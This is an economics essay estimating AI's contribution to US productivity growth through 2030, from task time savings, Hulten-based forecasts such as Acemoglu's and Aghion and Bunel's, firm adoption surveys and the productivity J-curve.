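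The finding covers tasks that a computer can grade. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR said that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Models improving twice as fast also doesn't mean that output per employee has doubled, because research also depends on computing power and on how hard the remaining problems are. I would still be surprised if gains of this size came from a tool that saved its users only a few percent of their time.

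Industries other than software will probably gain less for now. Software is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a lawyer may not discover a flaw in a contract for years. Nurses and bricklayers do much of their work by hand. Few tasks from restaurants, building sites, shops or hospitals appear in Anthropic's sample of conversations.

### The saving per task in late 2026

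Converting the newer results into time saved makes them easier to compare:

| Evidence | Time saved per task (percent) | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, new developers, late 2025 | 4 | Too low |
| METR trial, returning developers, late 2025 | 18 | Too low |
| Microsoft engineers, early 2026 | 19 | Could go either way |
| Ju and Aral, advertisements | 33 | Could go either way |
| METR survey, value of work, early 2026 | 29–50 | Too high |
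| Claude conversations, 2025 | 80 | Too high |

A defensible estimate is that AI saves 20 to 40 percent of the time on tasks for which people now choose to use it, counting the time spent checking and correcting its output. This means 25 to 67 percent more output per hour on those tasks. The low end is close to the results for experienced developers, whose tools have improved since then. The high end includes only part of the savings users report. The saving is probably larger on many coding tasks, and it is smaller on tasks that need a lot of checking.

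The range is likely to rise quickly. *METR Time Horizons* finds that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. Time savings rise more slowly because people still have to find longer tasks to hand over and check the results.

Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These figures are equivalent to time savings of 23, 50 and 60 percent. If the true savings are half as large, they rose by about 14 percentage points in the first year and would rise by 5 in the second. At 5 points a year, a 30 percent saving today would reach 50 percent by late 2030, which would double output per hour on the tasks where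 AI is used.

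## From time saved on tasks to national productivity

People who use AI for a task save perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the time it takes. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, we need to know how much of the country's work consists of such tasks. Most economists use the same short multiplication, but their estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth range from about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, mostly because they use different inputs.

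### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper, national TFP rises by the percentage saved times the activity's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 1 percent of GDP and software cuts its cost by 10 percent. The country can then produce as much as before with 0.1 percent less labour and capital, so TFP is 0.1 percent higher.

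For small changes, we can estimate the effect on national productivity from the direct saving alone, without knowing where the spare bookkeepers go or how every other price changes. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers and machines where they earn the most, so moving a few more of them gains almost nothing. But the estimate does assume that the bookkeepers find other work about as valuable as their old jobs.

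A whole industry's productivity gain should be weighted by the industry's sales divided by GDP. These weights add up to more than one because industries sell to each other. Cheaper accounting, for example, also lowers a builder's costs.

For AI, economists usually split the calculation into four parts:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of the cost

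Tasks count in proportion to their value, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. The first two terms give the share of all tasks on which firms end up using AI. The other two give the total cost saving on each of those tasks. Labour's share is included because a task also uses offices and equipment, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to the ten years after 2024. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs:

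1. AI could do, or greatly speed up, 20 percent of tasks.
2. Firms will find AI worth using on 23 percent of those, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046).
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27 percent. Labour is 53.5 percent of their cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144).
4. TFP therefore rises by 0.66 percent (0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066).

That is the total gain over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage point a year. The April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent, which the multiplication yields if labour's share is 57 percent instead of 53.5. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the draft, warns that the 0.71 percent is not an annual figure, and adds that 0.71 percentage point a year would be plausible.

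Acemoglu took his inputs from only a few studies. The 27 percent is the average of the early results for writers (40 percent) and customer support agents (14 percent). The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision (software that interprets images). They estimated that American firms would gain from using AI on only that share of the visual tasks it could do, given what it cost at the time.

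### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage point a year. Changing Acemoglu's inputs to theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Input changed | Acemoglu (percent) | Aghion and Bunel (percent) | TFP gain over ten years after the change (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
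| None | | | 0.66 |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23 | 50 | 4.3 |
| Labour cost saving | 27 | 40 | 6.4 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5 | 57 | 6.8 |

The first two changes multiply the result by 6.5 and the other two by only 1.6. So the two papers disagree mainly about how much of the economy's work AI will affect, and much less about how useful it will be for that work. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is also uncertain, since the studies they review would support anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

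Acemoglu's estimate that 20 percent of GDP is exposed to AI is probably too low. It relies on Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks by how much of the work AI could do: none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, they also scored these categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, points out that Acemoglu mistook the scores for percentages. Acemoglu therefore assumed AI could do only 50 percent of the work in the middle category, and left it out. Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group, includes that category and uses the midpoint of each range. This doubles exposure to 40 percent of GDP.

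Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study that compares AI with the abilities a job requires, which is a looser test than asking whether AI can do a particular task. They acknowledge that the study doesn't measure exposure as a share of GDP, but assume that the share it does measure is similar.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about the share worth automating. The 23 percent would hold for ten years only if AI stopped getting cheaper. In the projections they cite, the share rises to about 50 percent in ten years if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and to 80 percent if costs halve every year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the same chip performance falls by 31 percent a year, which is between those two rates. But the projections are for computer vision, and the 50 percent applies at the end of the ten years, so the share in 2030 would be lower.

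The two papers' estimates of labour cost savings are closer together. Aghion and Bunel add the 56 percent figure from the early programming experiment, and for support agents they use the 25 percent gain reached after a few months instead of the initial 14 percent. Both papers' estimates fall within the 20 to 40 percent range that newer evidence supports.

If 40 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, half of those are worth automating, AI saves 30 percent of the labour cost on them, and labour is 55 percent of total cost, TFP rises by 3.3 percent over ten years. That is five times Acemoglu's estimate and half of Aghion and Bunel's.

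### How investment enlarges the gain

A rise in TFP usually raises GDP by more than the same percentage. When workers and machines produce more, another machine earns more than before, so firms invest until the return falls back to normal. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of national income and labour 60 percent. In growth accounting with no change in hours worked,

GDP gain = TFP gain + 0.4 × capital gain

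In the long run, capital tends to grow in line with GDP. Setting the capital gain equal to the GDP gain and rearranging gives

GDP gain = TFP gain ÷ 0.6

Each 1 percent of extra TFP therefore raises GDP by about 1.7 percent once capital has caught up. Labour productivity rises by the same amount because hours are unchanged.

Firms can buy laptops within weeks, but new factories and power lines take years to build, so part of the investment prompted by AI gains in 2029 would not add to output until after 2030.

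### Other estimates on the same scale

Economists report TFP, labour productivity or GDP, some as an annual rate and others as a ten-year total. The table converts them all to labour productivity growth, dividing TFP estimates by 0.6 where the source gives no labour productivity figure. The conversion ignores any delay in investment. Most of these estimates are averages over about ten years.

| Estimate | Published figure | Labour productivity growth from AI (percentage points a year) |
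|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66 percent higher in ten years | 0.11 |
| CBO | 0.1 point a year of TFP growth | 0.17 |
| Penn Wharton | TFP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 | 0.25 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 point a year of TFP growth | 0.4–0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points a year of labour productivity growth | 0.4–1.3 |
| Haskel | Up to 1 point a year of labour productivity growth | Up to 1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 point a year of TFP growth | 1.1 |
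| OECD economists, 2026 | Up to 0.9 point a year of TFP growth | Up to 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Nearly 1.5 points a year of labour productivity growth | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 points a year of labour productivity growth | 1.8 |

Only Anthropic's estimate comes close to the extra 1.9 points a year that 4 percent growth requires. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that CBO's forecast already includes 0.1 point of TFP growth from AI.

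Arnon's estimate is low despite his higher figure for exposure, because he keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent for the share worth automating and expects firms to adopt AI about as gradually as they did earlier technologies. He estimates that AI will add 0.09 percentage point to TFP growth in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. If the contribution rises steadily from 2027 to 2030, TFP would be about 0.5 percent higher after those four years. He also estimates the same 1.5 percent gain for GDP as for TFP, so his GDP figure leaves out the extra investment included in the table.

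Filippucci, Gal and Schief, three economists at the OECD, have raised their estimates over time. In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), they assume a 30 percent cost saving per task and model how industries buy from each other, so that a gain in one lowers costs for the industries that buy from it. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* summarises their 2025 work, whose range for the US and Britain covers slow, medium and fast adoption. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they project gains for 65 American industries separately and find the largest in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work.

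*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many of these estimates, including Goldman Sachs's. The Goldman estimate covers the ten years "following widespread business adoption", though people often quote it as a forecast for the next ten years. When Goldman added AI to its growth forecasts in October 2023, it expected a boost of only 0.1 percentage point in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). That forecast is old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Still, AI can add a lot to average growth over a decade while adding little in the first few years.

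Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors base their estimate on what firms spend on software, research and other intangible assets, and how much such spending has added to growth before. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, the announcement of a talk by Haskel, gives their central estimate as up to 1 point a year in the US and about 0.3 in Europe. Their method doesn't use the task formula, so it is some reassurance that the result falls in the middle of the range.

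### Anthropic's 1.8 points

Anthropic's figure, the highest in the table, starts from its estimate that Claude cuts the time a task takes by about 80 percent. Anthropic weights each task by its share of wages and assumes no gain on tasks missing from its sample of conversations. It spreads the total gain over ten years and assumes that by the end of that period everyone will use AI for every task in the sample. The implied TFP gain is about 1.1 percentage points a year.

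Anthropic calls this an exercise based on current usage, not a prediction. In January 2026, it repeated the exercise with a million conversations and adjusted for Claude's failures, so if Claude succeeded at a task two thirds of the time, only two thirds of the saving counted. That cut the estimate to 1.2 percentage points for people using the Claude app and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Allowing for work that AI can't speed up reduced the estimates further, to between 0.6 and 0.8.

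The result also depends heavily on which tasks Anthropic counts. Its main estimate includes only tasks that appear in at least 200 of the million conversations. If it included tasks with as few as 15, the gain would be about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic chose the threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the match doesn't independently confirm that estimate. A few conversations can show that AI can help with a task somewhere, but not that it would cut the time by 80 percent everywhere people do that task. Leaving out rare tasks altogether probably understates the gain.

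### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small savings, but an 80 percent saving is large. Anthropic measures each saving as the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new times. This gives 0.105 for a 10 percent saving, which is close to 0.10, but 1.61 for an 80 percent saving, which is about twice 0.80. Using plain percentages would therefore cut Anthropic's 1.8 points roughly in half.

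The logarithm is the right choice if total spending on tasks stays the same when they get cheaper, because people buy more of them. If people buy less than that, spending shifts towards tasks AI hasn't sped up, and the true gain is smaller than the logarithm implies. The choice matters much less at the savings of 20 to 40 percent that trials support. For example, the logarithm converts a 30 percent saving into a gain of 0.36.

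### Acemoglu's reasons for caution

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as writing a short document, where a good result is fairly clear. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there may be no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for this, he estimated in his draft that the ten-year gain would be below 0.55 percent. In Fortune (2024), he wrote that doctors, for example, could benefit from AI in diagnosis and prescribing but would need "much more reliable AI models" than chatbots.

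This worry was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker now. AI has improved rapidly at software development, which involves many context-dependent decisions. In Anthropic's January data, Claude succeeded at 66 percent of tasks that required a college education and 70 percent of those that required less than a high school education, so difficulty made only a small difference. The harder tasks also showed larger time savings. However, Claude judged its own success, and people may not have asked it for help with the hardest parts of their jobs.

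A more basic objection is that Acemoglu's formula treats AI as a one-time improvement. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that switching from a worker to a machine adds almost nothing to productivity by itself. A cost-conscious firm switches as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. It gains afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that this difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year across American industries. A task that became 3 percent cheaper each year would cost 26 percent less after ten years, and an estimate based on experiments from 2023 would miss that saving.

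The formula also leaves out some of the ways AI could raise output. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Acemoglu distinguishes four channels but bases his estimate on only two, automation and making people better at the tasks they keep. The other two are improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks. Arnon likewise excludes new products and changes in quality, and Aghion and Bunel exclude any help AI gives to research. The formula would therefore count the hours a drug company saves by using AI to write reports, but not the value of a better drug it finds with AI. These omissions mostly make the estimates too low, though AI could also lower quality, as it did for some of Alibaba's customers.

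Others worry that the gains could be smaller than Acemoglu's estimate. In conference comments on the draft of *The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI*, Benoît Cœuré (2024) of France's competition authority calls the approach conservative and leaves room for "upside surprises", but points out that the gains depend on competition. A few large companies control much of the computing power and data that AI needs. They could charge high prices or make it hard for customers to switch suppliers, either of which would slow adoption. Aghion and Bunel make a similar point about their own estimate. But in the US in 2026, several companies are competing hard to sell the best models, so I don't think weak competition is the main constraint before 2030.

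The omissions seem to matter more than the reasons for caution, at least over ten years, and Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is probably several times too low. The case is less clear for 2027 to 2030, because new products and better machines take time to affect output, as does the adoption that all the larger estimates assume.

### What 4 percent growth would require

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much AI use 4 percent growth would require. Output in 2030 would be about 8 percent higher with 4 percent annual growth than with 2 percent. If labour's share is 0.6 and capital has fully caught up, that requires 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 percent more TFP, or 1.2 percentage points a year. Extra capital provides the rest of the added output.

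Dividing 4.8 percent by the cost saving per task gives the share of the economy's tasks on which firms would have to use AI:

| Labour cost saving (percent) | Total cost saving (percent) | Share of all tasks needed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 45 |
| 27 (Acemoglu) | 14.4 | 33 |
| 40 (Aghion and Bunel) | 21.4 | 22 |
| 56 | 30.0 | 16 |

If AI saves as much per task as Acemoglu estimates, firms would have to use it on a third of all tasks, whereas he expected them to use it on 4.6 percent after ten years. A third is more than the 20 percent of tasks he thought AI could help with, and most of the 40 percent that Arnon counts as exposed. If AI cut the total cost of each task by 30 percent, a sixth of tasks would be enough, but labour costs on those tasks would have to fall by more than half, which is a larger cut than the better trials have found so far.

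These shares cover only work that people would otherwise have done without AI, so they exclude anything firms already did with AI in 2026. But firms can gain more from those tasks as AI improves. Suppose firms were already using AI on 5 percent of tasks in 2026 and saving 30 percent of the labour cost, which would have raised TFP by 0.8 percent. To add 4.8 percent more by 2030, they would have to raise the share of tasks to 35 percent if the saving stayed the same, or to 21 percent if it rose to 50 percent.

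The capital requirement is demanding too. For capital to catch up fully by 2030, the country's stock of buildings, machines and software would have to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would, adding 0.8 point a year to GDP growth. Data centres would supply about half of that if spending on them rose by 25 percent a year, but their contribution is already counted in the 8 percent. If only half of the extra capital were in place by 2030, TFP would have to rise by 6.4 percent. Using Acemoglu's figure for the saving, that would mean using AI on 44 percent of tasks.

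A newer model produces a GDP gain of about 8 percent with less AI use than the simple formula requires. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulate the economy to 2030, including displaced workers' search for jobs in other occupations. In their "substantial" scenario, firms use AI for 12 percent of tasks and GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). They assume a saving of about 36 percent per task. With that saving, measured in logarithms as they do, the simple formula would require firms to use AI for 18 percent of tasks to produce the same gain.

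The difference comes from how much GDP rises for a given gain in TFP. MIT Stone Center puts the scenario's TFP gain at 3.1 percent, so GDP rises 2.7 times as much as TFP, compared with 1.7 times in the calculation above. Part of the reason may be that automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, which encourages firms to invest more than they would after an ordinary rise in efficiency. But the extra investment would also have to be in place by 2030, and 12 percent of tasks is still more than two and a half times the share Acemoglu expected after ten years.

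## Adoption by firms and the delay before gains appear

For AI to produce 4 percent growth at plausible savings per task, firms would have to use it on roughly a fifth to a third of all work by 2030. Surveys suggest that AI now assists with about 8 percent of work. That share is rising, but firms have to reorganise before they get the full benefit, and the national accounts treat much of that effort as if it produced nothing.

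### Why the adoption figures differ

Figures for AI use in 2026 range from 6 percent to nearly 90 percent, mostly because they count different things:

| What counts as use | Date (2026) | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations worldwide that regularly use AI in at least one function | May–June | Nearly 90 |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data that paid for AI | September | 56 |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | May | 45 |
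| US workers who used it for work in the past week | Second quarter | 39 |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November | 25 |
| US employees who use AI every day | February | 13 |
| US work hours spent with generative AI | Second quarter | 6 |

The best figure for firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes every two weeks. The share using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Earlier figures aren't comparable because, until November 2025, Census asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Asking about any business function instead raised the share from about 10 to 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026 Census changed the wording again, to ask about "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026,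 *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). This change seems to have made little difference so far.

Most American firms are very small, so counting each firm equally gives a low adoption rate. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that the 18 percent of firms using AI last winter employed 32 percent of workers. If that ratio still holds, the 25 percent of firms using AI today employ about 44 percent of workers. Only about a tenth of businesses answered the survey, so the figures could be off if those businesses differ from the rest.

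The figure of nearly 90 percent comes from a McKinsey survey that asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their own organisations. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. A multinational counts as a user if its marketing department writes advertisements with a chatbot. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and its customers are probably keener on technology than the average firm. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's data also leave out free tools and don't measure how much staff use the tools their company pays for.

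Surveys of workers agree fairly well after accounting for differences in their questions. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers have used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) cites a Gallup finding that half of employees use AI at work, but only 28 percent use it at least a few times a week.

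### How much work AI assists

More than a billion people use AI, but that number is a poor guide to how much businesses rely on it for production, because most of those people live outside the US and many use AI only in their free time. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 55 percent use generative AI outside work, while 45 percent of workers use it in their jobs.

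Workers who use generative AI on the job use it for a small share of their hours. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Since 39.2 percent of workers had used it in the past week, the average user spent about 16 percent of their work hours with it, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

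Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use generative AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70 percent. Bonney and colleagues found the same pattern in firms, where 57 percent of those using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production and distribution are among the functions least likely to use it.

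Workers also estimated how much time AI saves them, and their estimates total 2.2 percent of all work hours. For every 100 hours worked, people spend 6.3 using AI on tasks that would otherwise have taken 8.5. They therefore save 26 percent of the time on those tasks, within the 20 to 40 percent range that the trials support. This also means that AI assists with about 8 percent of all work, already more than the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu expected after ten years.

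Workers surveyed in late 2024 reported using AI for 4.1 percent of work hours and saving 1.6 percent, which works out to a 28 percent saving on the assisted work. AI models improved greatly over the next year and a half, but the average reported saving did not rise. New users may have work less suited to AI, or may not yet know how to use the tools well. The survey may also miss some of the gain from agents, because someone who leaves an agent running for an afternoon may report only the few minutes spent giving instructions.

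The increase in time saved, from 1.6 to 2.2 percent, would have added about 0.4 percentage point a year to growth in output per hour if people spent the saved time on equally valuable work. The true figure could be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. It could also be higher, because AI use is concentrated in well-paid occupations, where an hour saved is worth more than average.

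### The adoption curve to 2030

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. At first few people know how to use them, then adoption speeds up as others copy the early users and suppliers improve the product, and finally it slows because those left have the least to gain. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

adoption = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

The ceiling is the share that eventually adopts, k sets the speed, and t₀ is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. If everyone eventually adopts, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year.

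AI adoption by firms looks like the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* finds that, under the old Census wording, growth sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Under the wording used from November 2025 to early October 2026, the ratio of users to non-users grew at a rate of about two thirds a year. At that rate, adoption would reach 68 percent of firms by mid-2030. If only half of firms will ever use AI, a curve fitted to the same data reaches 46 percent by then. Less than a year of data can't show whether the ceiling is half of firms or all of them, because the two curves look almost the same until adoption gets close to a ceiling.

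Firms' plans predict their AI use well over shorter periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that AI use in mid-2025 matched what firms had planned at the start of the year. A BEA paper covered by TechInformed found that just over 21 percent of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with slightly over 20 percent that had expected to. But it is much easier to predict whether a firm will use AI than how much of its work will change.

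The share of hours spent with AI is more useful for estimating growth. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will be about 12 percent by mid-2030. If it follows an S-curve, it will be 14 percent with a ceiling of 20 percent of hours, or 16 percent with a ceiling of 40. With no ceiling, it will be 18 percent. The straight-line and S-curve projections both rest on a small survey. TechInformed reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed put the share at 5.2 percent in early 2026, so about half of the increase since late 2024 may have come in a single quarter. That jump could be noise or the start of an acceleration.

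The effect on productivity follows from the hours spent with AI and the saving on each task:

hours saved = hours with AI × saving ÷ (1 − saving)

The table shows how much the increase in saved hours from 2026 to 2030 would add to annual productivity growth:

| Hours with AI in 2030 (percent) | Saving stays at 26 percent | Saving rises to 40 percent | Saving rises to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
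| 12 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

These estimates are generous because they assume that saved time goes into equally valuable work and that firms buy enough extra equipment for that work. If investment didn't respond at all, the gains would be about 40 percent smaller. The estimates also include the roughly 0.4 percentage point a year that AI may already be contributing.

If the saving per task doesn't improve, wider use would leave growth far short of 4 percent. If adoption follows the S-curve and the average saving rises to 40 percent, AI could supply nearly all of the extra growth needed to reach 4 percent. Better agents could achieve that, but the saving would have to rise across ordinary office work as well as programming, and the survey shows no increase yet.

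### What forecasters assume

Oxford Economics expects adoption to accelerate towards the end of this decade and reach 80 percent of possible applications by 2040 in most advanced economies. In the model behind this forecast, AI makes the US economy 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade (Santaniello and Moroz 2026, *Modelling AI’s macroeconomic impact*). Santaniello and Moroz also model a faster path, in which the benefits become obvious sooner, and a slower one, in which governments restrict AI after a political backlash.

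That forecast is less aggressive than it sounds. If AI could help with 40 percent of all work, as Arnon estimates, it is already used for about a fifth of that work. If that share followed an S-curve to 80 percent in 2040, it would reach 37 percent in 2030. That equals 15 percent of all work, compared with the roughly 20 percent implied by the survey trend.

Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI is used on 30 percent of tasks after ten years, and Anthropic's estimate assumes universal use on the tasks it counts. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI is used on only 12 percent of tasks by 2030, yet GDP is 8.3 percent higher. If their 12 percent measured the same kind of use as the 8 percent in today's surveys, AI should already have raised GDP by several percent. More likely, much of today's use, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up an email, is too light to count as adoption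 in their model.

### The productivity J-curve

To get more from AI than time saved on tasks like email, firms have to redesign how they work. They may need to clean up their data, train staff, and decide which results a person should check. The time this takes is an investment because it brings gains in later years. The national accounts count spending on software and research as investment, but mostly leave out time spent on training and reorganisation. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the result the productivity J-curve, a dip in measured productivity followed by a larger rise.

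Take a firm whose staff work 100 hours and produce $100 of goods per hour, or $10,000 in all. In the first year it puts 10 of those hours into reorganising around AI. In the second year everyone goes back to ordinary work, and output per hour is 20 percent higher:

| | Before | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | $10,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Unmeasured investment | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
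| Full output | $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Growth in measured productivity | | −10 percent | +33 percent |
| Growth in full productivity | | 0 percent | +20 percent |

The statistics understate productivity growth in the first year because they don't count some of what staff produce. They overstate it in the second year, partly because the firm has stopped investing and partly because growth is measured from an artificially low level. They overstate TFP growth further because the accounts don't include the $1,000 investment as capital. Some of the extra $2,000 is a return on that investment, but the accounts attribute all of it to efficiency.

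For the whole economy, the error in measured growth depends on how fast unmeasured investment is changing. If that investment rose from 1 percent of GDP in 2026 to 3 percent in 2030, measured growth would be about half a point a year too low. The boost to measured growth would come after firms reduced that investment. This makes 4 percent growth by 2030 harder to reach, because if adoption accelerates late in the decade, as Oxford Economics expects, many firms will still be paying to reorganise then.

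### Evidence from firms

Evidence of a dip is limited. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper as confirming the J-curve among early users of industrial AI. But fitting AI into a factory probably takes much more reorganisation than giving office staff a chatbot, so the result may not carry over to offices. An Atlanta Fed paper from March 2026, also covered by TechInformed, found productivity gains that vary by sector.

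*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms in the four-country survey mentioned earlier use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity. Tabarrok reports similar Census results on employment. Of the firms asked last winter, 95.7 percent had seen no effect in the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

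One explanation for the delay is that most firms haven't begun the expensive work of reorganizing around AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) offers some signs of deeper change. In its survey of 1,106 workers, 20 percent said AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor.

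The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain works out to less than half a point a year. Output at those firms would grow only about 0.3 point a year faster, so the gain to GDP would also depend on whether the people they no longer employ find work elsewhere. Executives could easily be wrong about a technology changing this quickly, and those surveyed used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. But they decide how fast their firms reorganise, and they don't expect productivity growth to come close to doubling.

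Messer, who founded an AI company, thinks the gains will take five to eight years to appear, compared with about fifteen for computers. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they would appear between late 2027 and late 2030. Gains that arrive as late as 2030 can add little to average growth measured from 2027.

### Why adoption could be faster than before

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, partly because firms had to buy machines and rearrange buildings around them. Most AI runs in someone else's data centre, and a worker can start using it in a browser, as many do without waiting for their employer. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms had adopted AI in a business function, while workers used generative AI in 23 percent of firms, including some that had not adopted AI in this way.

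Using AI for one task also seems to lead workers to use it for others. Bick and colleagues compared users in similar jobs and found that those with at least six months' experience used AI for 0.4 more tasks, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Early users may simply be more enthusiastic, so the researchers also compared workers whose other tasks happened to suit AI more or less well. They estimate that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. If that is right, workers will use AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve.

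AI computing is getting cheaper, so some uses that aren't worth paying for in 2026 will be by 2029. Agents can offset these savings by using far more computing per task.

AI may differ most from earlier technologies in that it can help install itself. Connecting a new system to a company's old databases used to take programmers months, and coding agents can now write much of the code needed. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. Among respondents from large organisations, 40 percent said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent, so agents haven't yet made adoption easy for everyone.

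### What slows it down

Rules on privacy and liability seem to matter most in clerical and medical work. Based on what AI can do, Bick and colleagues would expect 61 percent of medical secretaries to use it, but only 17 percent do. For bank tellers, the figures are 52 and 18 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest confidential data, compliance requirements and rigid procedures as reasons, though these workers may also have less technical training or less to gain from working faster. Regulated industries can still use AI for less sensitive tasks. A clinic, for example, can write its newsletter with AI long before it lets AI prepare a patient's records. In early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all firms.

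Unreliable output limits how much work a firm can hand over to AI. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a ten-step process without an error only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Someone then has to check the work, which for a tax return or a prescription may take nearly as long as doing it. Security is a related problem. An agent needs access to a company's email, files or payments to be very useful, but with that access a mistake or an attack can do much more damage.

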